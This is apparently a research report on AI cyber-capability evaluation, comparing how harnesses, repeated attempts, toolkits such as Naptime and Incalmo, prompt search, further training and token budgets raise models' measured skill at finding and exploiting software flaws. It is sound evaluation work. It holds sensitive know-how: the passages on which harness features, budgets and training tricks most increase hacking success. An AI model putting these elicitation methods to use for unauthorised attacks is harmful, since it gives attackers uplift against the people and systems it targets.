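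| False alarms | About 50 for each true report, by Heelan's estimate |
| Cost | Unknown; about 10 million tokens of input |
| Human work | Heelan chose the target, bug class and code, and recognised the true report; hours unknown |
| Confirmation | Heelan judged the report correct; kernel developers accepted his fix |
| Exploit | None reported |
| Dates | Fix on April 25, 2025; Heelan's account in May |

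Published work often omits even basic details. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) found that only 16.4% of the papers it analysed gave the exact model version, although more than 80% of the researchers surveyed considered this essential. A developer can update a model without changing its name, so a later tester may unknowingly use a different one. The same guideline requires the exact wording of prompts. Heelan published his, but he had deleted the accompanying code file and had to recreate it. He believed the new file was effectively identical, but didn't repeat the experiment with it.

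The number of runs matters even when each run involves a long search. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran several models twice on the same software and counted only the vulnerabilities that passed review. A model's count could change by a third from one run to the next. After a change to the harness, one model's count rose by 5 in one run and fell by 17 in the other. Anyone who had published only the better run would have reached a wrong, or at least unsupported, conclusion about the harness.

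Confirmation needs its own entry because a check that appears to succeed may be faulty. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) re-examined published work in which language models helped confirm known vulnerabilities. In 20 of 30 cases where the check appeared to detect the flaw, it failed a comparison with the patched software. A check that still reports a flaw after the flaw is repaired must be detecting something else. Heelan could have run a similar comparison by giving o3 the repaired logoff code 100 times and counting how often it still reported the flaw.

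Lin and colleagues warn that demonstrations often omit the number of attempts behind a success. Heelan gives that number, which makes his experiment much more informative than most announcements of a single find. By Lin and colleagues' standards, the new flaw still shows mainly that such a find is feasible. It doesn't establish how often o3 could do the same in other programs.

### The skill that o3's tests did not measure

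Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, tested o3's ability to find vulnerabilities before release, and says that the models sometimes had the target's source code. But its 29% average for o3 combines finding flaws with exploiting them, so it doesn't separately measure how well o3 found them. British and American government institutes also had early access for cyber tests, though OpenAI's system card does not give their results.

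None of the published tests measured whether o3 could find unknown flaws in real, maintained software by reading its source code. A test of this skill has to count false reports as well as hits, and it needs enough attempts to detect a success rate of around 1%. Heelan measured part of this skill, with an expert choosing where to look and checking the answers. OpenAI's High threshold requires more, since its vulnerability clause covers automated discovery and exploitation together.

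## Separating the harness from repeated attempts and benchmark flaws: Naptime and CyberSecEval 2

Heelan gave o3 a different task from those in OpenAI's system card, so it is hard to say why the results differed. Another case allows a closer comparison because the outsiders reran a published test. In April 2024, Meta released a benchmark of hacking tasks on which no language model did very well. Two researchers at Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days, then gave some of the same tasks to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, one of the models Meta had tested. They raised its score on one group of tasks from 0.05 to 1.00. They changed several conditions and published the scores at most stages, so readers can estimate how much each change contributed.

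### Meta's test

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) built tests in *CYBERSECEVAL 2* to track how well models could exploit software flaws. Most of the tests were randomly generated programs of about 100 lines, each with a planted flaw. The generator also produced an input that triggered the flaw, which guaranteed that a solution existed. Because the programs were new, a model could not have memorised the answers.

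Project Zero used two groups of these tests, buffer overflow and memory corruption. In a buffer overflow, a program copies the user's input into a space too small for it, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. In Meta's buffer overflow tests, that memory holds a number. A model scored 0.5 for an input that changed the number and 1.0 for one that changed it to a value in a required range. The memory corruption tests covered more kinds of flaw and gave no partial credit.

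The model received the program's whole source file and had to reply with only the input string. It could not run the program, and Glazunov and Brand (2024), the Project Zero researchers, note that it was also not allowed to write out its reasoning. Meta tested GPT-4 Turbo because the original GPT-4 could not guarantee output in the required format. Meta asked each model several times but averaged the results, so an occasional success added little to the score.

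Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, has the raw scores of ten models. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest on the buffer overflow tests, at 0.047. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". They added that models with better general coding ability scored higher, so the scores would probably rise. Hugging Face's post introducing the public leaderboard, *CyberSecEval 2*, repeated the conclusion but did not mention that the models had worked without tools or reasoning.

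### Naptime's principles and tools

Glazunov and Brand thought that Meta had made the tasks "unrealistically difficult". Human researchers form a guess about a flaw, test it and revise it, and Meta's format ruled this out. The two researchers proposed five principles for testing models on such work:

- The model should have room to reason at length.
- It should be able to interact with the program, so that it can correct near misses.
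- It should have specialised tools, like those a human researcher uses.
- Software should check automatically, and with certainty, whether a solution works.
- Testers should start several independent runs, because models are poor at pursuing several ideas within one run.

Their harness, Naptime, gives the model four tools. A code browser shows the source of any function and where else the program uses it. A Python interpreter does calculations and builds precise inputs. A debugger runs the program on an input and shows what happens in the program's memory. A reporter lets the model give up or declare success, and if the model declares success, the harness checks whether the program crashed. Each run could last up to 16 steps.

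A published example shows how the feedback helps. The test program expects a number, then the length of a piece of text, then the text. GPT-4's answer to Meta's prompt put letters where the length should be. In Naptime, the model's first input contained the same mistake, but the debugger returned the program's error message. The model identified the mistake, and its second input triggered the flaw.

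### GPT-4 Turbo's gains on buffer overflows

Glazunov and Brand measured these scores for GPT-4 Turbo. "Crash detector" refers to a change in how they recognised success on the memory corruption tests, and the last column gives the results after they removed an unintended easy solution.

| Conditions | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, 1 answer | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
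| Same, with better crash detector | not applicable | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 answers (with detector for memory corruption) | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 run | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 runs | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

The harness contributes most of the gain on buffer overflows, though its share depends on whether it or the repeated attempts are added first. Repeated attempts alone add 0.18, and adding the harness to them adds another 0.80. If the harness is added first, it adds 0.69 and the attempts add 0.29.

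Even 0.18 overstates what repetition achieved by itself. Every success without the harness earned half marks, which a model could get by producing an input of roughly the right length. At 0.20, GPT-4 Turbo had therefore earned half marks on about 40% of the tasks and fully solved none. Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 with further attempts.

However, one Naptime run is more than one guess, because the model can use several of its 16 steps to test inputs. Some of the harness's 0.69 may come from these extra tries. A fairer comparison would be with 16 answers to Meta's prompt. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.12 with ten answers and 0.20 with 20, so 16 answers would score somewhere between the two, still far below 0.71.

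The harness helped a weaker model much less. With 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 without Naptime and 0.21 with it. To use the harness, a model has to request source code, write working Python, run the program and report the result, all in one run. Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models struggled to do all of this reliably.

### GPT-4 Turbo's gains on memory corruption

To pass a memory corruption test, the model had to make the program crash. But programs can misuse memory without crashing, so Glazunov and Brand rebuilt the test programs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it detects certain kinds of memory misuse. This raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32 with the same model, prompt and number of answers.

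Not all of this was corrected measurement error, because at least in the published example, the better detector also made the task easier. The original program in that example crashes only if the overflow writes one particular four-letter string into the neighbouring memory. With AddressSanitizer, the overflow alone ended the run in success.

Naptime uses AddressSanitizer too, so its proper baseline is 0.32. From there, 20 answers without the harness add 0.10 and a single run with the harness adds 0.04. Together they add 0.44, far more than the sum of the two. The extra gain from combining them is

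0.76 − 0.36 − 0.42 + 0.32 = 0.30

This part of the improvement comes from the harness and the repeated attempts together. It fits Glazunov and Brand's argument for independent runs, since the harness can keep whichever run works. Without the harness, GPT-4 Turbo gained little from answers beyond the first ten, scoring 0.40 with ten and 0.42 with 20.

A tester who tried the harness only once per task might have dismissed it. One Naptime run scored slightly lower than ten answers to Meta's prompt. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.26 in a single run with the harness and 0.28 in a single answer without it. Glazunov and Brand give no margins of error, so these small differences may be due to chance, but neither comparison shows the large gain that appeared with 20 runs.

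### The shortcut, the baseline and the prompt

While reviewing the memory corruption results, Glazunov and Brand noticed that some of the generated programs had a much easier solution than Meta intended. One function in these programs accepted only certain characters and was written to crash on any others. A model could pass by supplying a wrong character, without corrupting memory.

With that crash removed, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55, while its score with Meta's original setup fell only from 0.16 to 0.12, so the shortcut had inflated the result with the harness much more. A model with tools and many attempts has more chances to find an unintended solution, so a tester who improves the harness should also read through the successful attempts.

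The corrected scores give the best estimate of what each change contributed to the total gain of 0.43. The detector accounts for 0.14. The harness and the repeated attempts each add 0.06 on their own, and combining them adds another 0.17.

Project Zero's announcement gave the improvement on these tests as 0.24 to 0.76, which compares GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected final score with a baseline from a different model, Mistral Small. In the raw scores on Hugging Face, Mistral Small had the highest score on this group of tests, at 0.24, and GPT-4 Turbo had 0.16. Comparing top scores is legitimate, but anyone who reads the figures as one model's improvement will underestimate the gain, because GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected score rose almost fivefold rather than threefold.

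Mistral Small's lead may not have been real either. Its raw score matches 41 successes in 174 answers, and GPT-4 Turbo's matches 41 in 257. If those are the actual counts, the two models had the same number of successes, and Mistral Small scored higher only because Meta counted fewer of its answers. Glazunov and Brand could not check this with Naptime because they had trouble running the harness reliably with Mistral's models.

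The prompt also mattered. Meta's instructions for the buffer overflow tests did not mention that the model had to exploit a flaw, and Glazunov and Brand at first left this out of Naptime's prompt too. They then added one sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it to get a score of 1.0. With 20 runs, the score of the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

Some of Gemini 1.5 Flash's apparent lack of ability was therefore a failure to understand the task. Glazunov and Brand report this experiment only for Naptime, so it is unclear how much the sentence would have helped under Meta's conditions. The experiment also shows that "the harness" is too broad a label for careful attribution, since changing the instructions can matter more than adding a tool.

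Naptime's scores were also lower bounds, because Glazunov and Brand had not searched extensively for the best settings. On the uncorrected memory corruption tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 0.60 to 0.76 when they allowed 32 steps per run instead of 16, and to 0.68 when they kept 16 steps but doubled the number of runs to 40. The later experiments in the next section vary tools and computing budgets more systematically.

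### Whether Meta's conclusion was wrong

Naptime showed that Meta's scores greatly understated what GPT-4 Turbo could do on these tasks. It is less clear whether Naptime also refuted Meta's conclusion. CyberSecEval 2 had said that reliably solving such tests would indicate "a significant breakthrough in exploiting vulnerabilities". GPT-4 Turbo then solved every buffer overflow task, but Glazunov and Brand, who achieved this result, did not see it as a breakthrough. They called the work "admittedly rather basic" and said that models needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work.

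Meta therefore made two mistakes that partly cancelled out. Its test conditions made scores too low, and its tasks were too easy for a high score to mean what Meta thought it would. Correcting only the conditions would have led to the opposite error of claiming that GPT-4 Turbo was a breakthrough in hacking.

The tasks were easier than finding flaws in real software. As in other CTFs, there was always a flaw, and the model could always reach it by supplying an input. In a large piece of software, much of the work is deciding where to look and understanding what an attacker can control. Glazunov and Brand compared the benchmark to the step in a human expert's review where the expert has already picked a small piece of code and tests it for crashes.

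Meta was also making a general remark about language models in early 2024, not judging GPT-4 Turbo, which is OpenAI's model. The remark wasn't tied to any threshold. Naptime is good evidence that a developer can badly underestimate a model by testing it without tools, but it doesn't show a developer wrongly clearing its own model for release.

Glazunov and Brand asked for harder and more realistic benchmarks. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, is a later example. According to Epoch AI, it uses 41 real flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and leaves the normal protections switched on. It records how far a model gets, from reaching the vulnerable code to running any code it chooses. The flaws are N-days, meaning they were already publicly known, so the benchmark measures only whether a model can exploit flaws, not whether it can find them.

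### How Meta tested Llama 3

Meta soon used the benchmark on its own models. Its report on the Llama 3 family, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), states that Llama 3 did no better on CyberSecEval 2's challenges than common security tools that don't use language models. This is closer to a release verdict than the April conclusion was.

Meta knew about Naptime by then. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, the July update of the benchmark, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that tools and a harness could improve results, and planned to explore this. For Llama 3, they kept the exploitation tests to a single prompt without tools. The largest model, Llama 3 405B, beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22%, which they judged was not a breakthrough.

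How models compare without a harness can be a poor guide to how they compare with one. On buffer overflows, GPT-3.5 Turbo almost matched GPT-4 Turbo without Naptime but fell far behind with it. Meta's result for Llama 3 405B therefore doesn't show whether a harness would have helped that model as much as Naptime helped GPT-4 Turbo or as little as it helped GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Wan and colleagues also argued that finding flaws in real software requires many steps of reasoning with feedback from analysis tools, and that current models could not do this. GPT-4 Turbo had just done something similar in Naptime, though on toy programs. Wan and colleagues' claim about real software was still defensible in July 2024, but a test without tools could not support it.

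The July update did add tests closer to real operations. In one, Llama 3 could run commands on a Linux machine and see the results while it tried to attack a Windows server with known vulnerabilities. Over 85 runs, it mapped the network's services well, but none of its exploitation attempts worked. Wan and colleagues rated the risk of autonomous attacks as low, but noted that they had not tried more advanced prompting and that a skilled user with a better harness might get further.

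Another test measured uplift by having 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts, spend an hour on a hacking challenge unaided and then an hour on a similar one with Llama 3 405B. With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and the experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Results varied so much between people that the study could have detected only a large effect. Because everyone worked unaided first, practice may also have contributed to the novices' improvement. The study is some evidence against a very large uplift, but it cannot rule out a moderate one.

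### From Naptime to Big Sleep

Project Zero and Google DeepMind developed Naptime into Big Sleep, an agent for finding flaws in real software. In October 2024, Big Sleep found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before it reached an official release. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

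Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model behind the find, had scored 0.01 on buffer overflows and 0.16 on memory corruption in the Naptime experiments when it gave a single answer to Meta's prompt. A reader could not have told from those scores that it could find a zero-day with the right help.

Some of that help came from people. The team chose SQLite after competitors in an AI security contest had found a less serious flaw there. The team then collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones by hand, and asked the agent to look for related problems that the developers had not fixed. This is easier than an open search because the agent starts from a specific piece of code. But the flaw the agent found was only loosely connected to the change it started from, so the team had not pointed it directly to the flaw.

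A detector helped here too. The version of SQLite that the agent tested had extra internal checks that ordinary releases leave out, and one of them stopped the program when the flaw occurred. The agent's report therefore came with an input that reliably caused a crash, so nobody had to pick it out from dozens of false alarms, as Heelan later had to with o3's reports. Google Project Zero describes one successful run but doesn't say how many failed, so the success rate is unknown.

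The team also tried to find the flaw by fuzzing and failed after 150 CPU-hours, but the fuzzer it chose is poorly suited to database queries. The usual fuzzing setups had missed the flaw because they left out the affected component or used an older version of it. These failures don't show that the agent was better than fuzzing in general, and the team thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

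Google has published less about some of the later finds. In July 2025, *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, which was known only to attackers and at risk of being exploited soon. According to TechRepublic's *Google’s Big Sleep Foils Hackers by Spotting SQLite Flaw Before Exploit*, Google's analysts had seen signs of a coming attack but couldn't identify the flaw, and passed what they knew to the agent. *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Joyce, 2025) says that a person in Big Sleep's place would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand.

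The analysts' information may have narrowed the search a great deal. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google declined to explain how the agent had stopped the attack. Without those details, we can't tell how much the analysts, the harness and the model each contributed, although we can separate such contributions for the 2024 benchmark.

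In August 2025, Google reported a first batch of 20 flaws in open-source software, including FFmpeg. TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues* says that Big Sleep found and reproduced each one by itself, and that a human expert reviewed the findings before Google reported them.

A confirmed flaw can be unimportant. It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* describes a Big Sleep report about a flaw in code that decodes video from a 1995 computer game, which affected the first 10 to 20 frames. FFmpeg's maintainers, many of them volunteers, objected that a very large company was sending them such reports without fixes. Their complaint was about priorities and doesn't show that the flaw was a false positive.

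By 2026, Google was routinely running this kind of search. Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* quotes the company as saying that Big Sleep and another tool, CodeMender, check changes to Chrome's code every 24 hours and stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users in May. Early that year, Google also built a new harness around its Gemini models to search Chrome's existing code.

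SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* reports that two Chrome releases in 2026 fixed 1,072 security flaws, more than the previous 23 releases combined. Google attributed the surge to AI. Both the models and the harnesses had changed since 2024, so it is impossible to tell from the total how much each contributed.

Meta's 2024 conclusion covered only the models of the time and no longer describes current ones. In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit vulnerabilities.

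## Measuring what tools, computing budget and training add: controlled experiments

Naptime's gains came from one benchmark of toy programs and from models released by mid-2024, so they are a poor guide to the elicitation gap in other tests. Estimating that gap requires experiments that keep the model the same and change one condition at a time. Few experiments do this fully, though several come close.

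### Prompts, tools and repeated attempts

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 hacking exercises for high-school students. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in the original tests, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 later solved 24 of the 81 that its testers used. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at the research group Palisade Research solved 81 of 85. They left out the other 15 because those tasks were broken, needed missing web pages or required the model to see images.

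The 40% and 95% scores come from different models and different sets of tasks, so the team's runs with GPT-4o give a cleaner comparison. In a harness close to the original, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten attempts. In the new harness, it solved 79 in only five attempts. Repeated attempts therefore added 17 tasks, and the new harness added at least 36 more.

In the simple new harness, the model wrote down its reasoning before each command and made a plan partway through. It had software that earlier versions of the agent had tried to use but lacked, and it could take 30 steps per attempt instead of 10. The best version, in which OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the plans, solved 81 tasks. The team then removed one feature at a time from this version. It solved 8 fewer tasks without the fixed format for commands and answers, 4 fewer with only 10 steps, and 3 fewer when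 either the plan or the extra software was removed.

Some of the successes may have come from memory. The agent occasionally submitted a flag that belonged to a different task, which suggests that its training data included some solutions. When the team told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it still got 9 right. Seven of these took only a step or two and may have been easy, but the test did not establish whether memory played a part.

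These results are now out of date. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025) reported that AI had mastered junior professional-level benchmarks within two years, and InterCode-CTF is so easy that it doesn't distinguish between current models.

### Toolkits that carry out part of the attack

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines and had Claude Sonnet 4 attack them through two harnesses. In one, the model typed its own commands, guided by a prompt that the team wrote with an expert at a leading AI company. In the other, Incalmo, the model gave broad orders, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs carried them out. Incalmo also kept a record of what the attack had found and could suggest routes to a target.

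Each harness had five attempts of up to 75 minutes on each of the 40 networks. A network counted as a success if the model reached at least one important machine or set of data in any attempt, which is a lenient standard. Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3 networks when typing its own commands and on 37 with Incalmo. With Incalmo, it reached every target on only 9 networks, but it succeeded in all five attempts on 28.

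The team also tested ten models on ten of the networks with parts of Incalmo removed. Without the broad orders, no model succeeded on any network, even though they could still choose from 19 smaller actions. Without access to the record and the suggested routes, models succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

Incalmo's programs selected and launched the exploits, so the jump from 3 to 37 doesn't measure Sonnet 4's own hacking skill. In a further test on three networks, Singer and colleagues had an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, do the planning and replace all five programs, and it failed on all three networks. It succeeded on all three when it replaced only the program that moves between machines. The networks also had no defenders and contained only known types of weakness.

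The result still matters for a verdict because Singer and colleagues published the toolkit, so an attacker could use it too. It is better evidence of how much a model and toolkit can do together than of whether the model can exploit flaws by itself.

Newer models can do some of Incalmo's work. Anthropic compared Claude models on a simulated network and found that Sonnet 3.5, with standard tools, stopped before finding a target. Sonnet 4.5, with the same tools, recognised the vulnerable program on its own. It could succeed on a minority of the networks without Incalmo, so a toolkit might still have helped on the rest.

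### Ready-made harnesses and open competitions

A developer may also get a low score by choosing the wrong existing harness. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model, alias2-mini, in five harnesses on 33 of the Cybench challenges. The model solved 15 challenges in each of the two harnesses built on commercial coding tools (Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex), 10 in each of two others, and 7 in the last.

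The weakest harness stopped after 100 turns or $10, so its budget may explain part of its shortfall. Most of the team works for the security company Alias Robotics, but the company's own harness came last, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the ranking.

Four of the harnesses together solved 17 challenges, and 19 when they ran side by side and shared their findings. But because four harnesses make four attempts at each challenge, running the best harness four times might have produced some of the same gain. Differences of two challenges could also be due to chance.

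The team chose a mid-level model because a frontier model would have solved so many of the easier challenges that the harnesses' scores would have differed less. The twofold difference is therefore probably larger than a developer would see with a frontier model on the same challenges.

Open competitions test many people's harnesses at once. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe two that Palisade Research helped to organise in March 2025. For the first, they offered $7,500 in prizes and chose 20 challenges, expecting their own harness to solve about half. It solved 14, while four of the seven AI entries solved 19 each.

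One of those four had taken about 500 hours to develop, and a second had taken 17. A third was Claude Code with a prompt for hacking challenges. The contest was too easy to show whether the extra development time improved results. In the second contest, which had 62 challenges, the 500-hour harness solved 20 and Claude Code solved 5. However, about two thirds of the challenges required interacting with other machines, which Palisade had not designed its Claude Code entry to do.

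These contests are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because entrants chose their own models. They also attract only some of the people who are good at this work. Petrov and Volkov invited nine companies that build hacking agents, and none accepted, although another company joined uninvited. Developers can also take part, and Anthropic entered Claude in the first contest, where it solved 19 of the 20 challenges.

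### Search and further training on a small budget

Outsiders can also change the model. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the InterCode-CTF score of Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a 2024 model with public weights, without help from people or stronger models. They used 54 tasks for practice and 36 for testing. Before any changes, the model solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt.

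The team compared five methods:

- making more attempts
- allowing longer runs
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure
- training the model on its own successful runs
- having the model redesign its harness

Rewriting the instructions worked best. With eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, costing less than $36, it raised the starting score by more than 40%, to over 80% of the tasks. Part of the gain came from repetition, because this method uses repeated attempts and the starting score allowed only one. But it also beat repeated attempts with unchanged instructions, so an ordinary pass@k score can understate what an attacker would achieve.

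The team further trained the model on only 33 successful runs. After five passes through them, the model did better than the original on the test tasks, whatever the number of attempts. After ten passes, it did better on the practice tasks with one attempt but worse with many, because its attempts had become too similar.

Someone attacking a copy of a program can start again after every failed attempt, but a website may lock an account after a few wrong passwords. Against a target that limits attempts, the attacker has to improve the model beforehand. Wei and colleagues found that further training and harness redesign needed more computing power than the methods used during an attack.

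The experiment used only 36 high-school-level tasks and one fairly small model, so it cannot show how much a frontier model would gain from these methods. It does show that skipping them saves a developer little money. Wei and colleagues list o3's system card among the reports that varied the number of attempts but none of the other four conditions.

### Larger token budgets

In 2024, giving a model more time often seemed to make no difference. *AI Cyber Risk Benchmark* (Ristea, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2024) had models try to trigger planted flaws in a web server and limited them to eight tries, because early tests showed no benefit from more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) says that this began to change with models released around November 2025.

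AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of the tasks yielded only to budgets between 10 and 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. Going from 1 to 2 million tokens therefore adds about as much as going from 25 to 50 million, though the second step uses 25 times as many additional tokens. AISI gives the illustrative example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 percentage points for each of about 4.6 doublings. A rise of that size could move a model across a threshold. Even at 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10.

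*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that all ten models tested on 71 of AISI's CTFs were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so their scores were lower bounds. On The Last Ones, where the limit was 100 million tokens, three of five models were still improving. The other two had levelled off, Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and a newer version of Mythos Preview at a high one. AISI had found the earlier version still improving at the same limit.

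The computing budget also affects estimates of how hard a task a model can complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off attempts at the hardest tasks first.

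The 14-hour figure is uncertain. AISI cautioned about earlier estimates of this kind, noting that only six of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more. In the CTF experiments, the models could check whether a flag was correct by submitting it. Someone searching real software for unknown flaws may have no such check, in which case a larger budget may produce more false reports as well as more finds.

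### Why the gains do not add up

Adding these gains together can overstate what a determined outsider could achieve, because two improvements may help the model solve the same tasks. Suppose planning alone would let it solve 30 tasks it had failed, and longer runs alone would also add 30, but 20 tasks are in both groups. Together they would add 40 tasks, not 60. Removing either one from the finished harness would then lose only 10 tasks, because the other is enough to solve the shared 20. So the small losses in Turtayev and colleagues' removal tests don't prove that planning or longer runs contributed little.

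Other improvements work only in combination, as the harness and repeated attempts did in part of Naptime. Repeated attempts also need enough tokens for each attempt. In the non-cyber tests in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, dividing a small budget among ten attempts often did worse than using it all on one. On a set of command-line tasks, ten attempts did better than one only when the total budget reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens. One improvement can also weaken another. Wei and colleagues found that longer training made repeated attempts less useful.

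Multiplying the effects is no safer. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, illustrate how small shortfalls could compound. If nine separate choices each preserved 95% of a model's ability, the test would show

0.95^9 ≈ 63%

of it. They point out that this treats the choices as independent, whereas in practice they interact and one can compensate for another. To learn what a combination achieves, a tester has to run that combination.

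### Which models gain most

Weak models can't take advantage of harnesses that give them more to do. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime because it struggled to use the tools. According to AISI, larger token budgets were also mostly wasted on many older models because the models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes.

Incalmo, by contrast, takes difficult work away from the model. Smaller models using it succeeded on 9 of 10 networks, while larger models typing their own commands succeeded on 2. *Cochise* (2026), which describes a harness for testing network security, notes that layers like Incalmo's improve smaller models' performance. As models have become more capable, researchers have gradually replaced complex harnesses with simpler ones.

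Newer models may need less harness because they can plan, keep track of their work and correct mistakes on their own. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results on software engineering tasks that fit this explanation. GPT-4o scored between 23% and 39% depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73% and 78%. A harness of about 100 lines of code came within a point of the best. But these figures come from different teams and cover different harnesses for the older and newer models.

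A more controlled experiment, Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), points the other way. Starace ran five recent models in three harnesses on general assistant tasks, such as searching the web and reading files. Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder tasks varied by 28 percentage points across harnesses, more than that of either weaker Claude model, although he had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points. The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14. One harness also had different tools from the other two. The experiment didn't involve hacking, but it is a good reason not to assume that the harness stops mattering as models improve.

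For hacking tests, the token budget may now be the more important omission. AISI found that newer models gain more than older ones from a larger budget. A developer that keeps last year's token limit may therefore underestimate this year's model by more than it underestimated last year's.

### The size of each gain

The rows in this table come from different models and tasks, so they don't rank the factors.

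| Factor | Measured gain | Could a developer have tested it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | GPT-4o: 26 to 43 of 85 tasks with ten attempts (Turtayev and colleagues) | Yes, cheaply |
| Simple harness design | GPT-4o: from 43 tasks with ten attempts to 79 with five (Turtayev and colleagues) | Yes; the project took about five weeks, according to Petrov and Volkov |
| Toolkit that carries out attack steps | Sonnet 4: 3 to 37 of 40 networks (Singer and colleagues) | Yes, but someone first had to build the toolkit |
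| Choice of existing harness | 7 to 15 of 33 challenges for a mid-level model (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues); differences of up to 28 points on non-cyber tasks (Starace) | Yes, for harnesses that already existed |
| Open competition | 19 of 20 challenges for the best entries, 14 for the organisers' own harness; models differed (Petrov and Volkov) | Partly; a developer could enter a contest or give selected teams early access |
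| Prompt search and further training | Best method: over 40% above the starting score for under $36 (Wei and colleagues) | Yes; developers can always retrain their own models, while outsiders often cannot |
| Larger token budget | About 8% of tasks needed 10 to 50 million tokens (AISI); manageable task length rose from about 2 to 14 hours between 2.5 and 50 million (AISI) | Yes, up to the budget it could afford; falling prices may later let outsiders exceed it |

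## Comparing models inside the same harness: GPT-5 and XBOW

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI published its verdict that GPT-5 was below the High threshold for cybersecurity. Eight days later, the company XBOW announced that GPT-5 had doubled the performance of its hacking agent. XBOW sells automated penetration tests, which are authorised attacks that look for flaws in a customer's systems. It compared GPT-5 with other models in the same harness, so its result does not show how much the harness improved GPT-5's performance.

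### OpenAI's verdict and the outside testers

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers several models, including gpt-5-thinking, the successor to o3, and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking performed about as well as o3 on CTFs and cyber ranges.

OpenAI ran and scored the CTFs the same way as for o3's release. Neither GPT-5 model improved on earlier releases, and o3 still had the highest score on the professional challenges.

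For the ranges, OpenAI increased the number of scenarios from two to five and ran 30 trials of each. gpt-5-thinking solved none without help and occasionally solved two of the easier ones with hints. The mini model did better, solving one easy scenario without help twice in 30 trials, which is about 65% under pass@12. With hints, it was also the first model to solve the online retailer scenario. OpenAI judged that these results were still insufficient to establish a significant risk, because the scenario solved without help did not require great depth of skill.

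The smaller model unexpectedly outscored gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI said this was probably because gpt-5-thinking typically made shorter attempts. If so, its score partly reflects how soon it stopped, and a harness that kept it working longer might have raised the score.

Pattern Labs tested gpt-5-thinking on its own challenges, with 50 turns for each attempt. The model's average success rate was 49% in simulated network attacks and 35% at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 29% for o3 on both. It matched o3's 51% at evading detection. It solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that GPT-5 was better than o3 but would still give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

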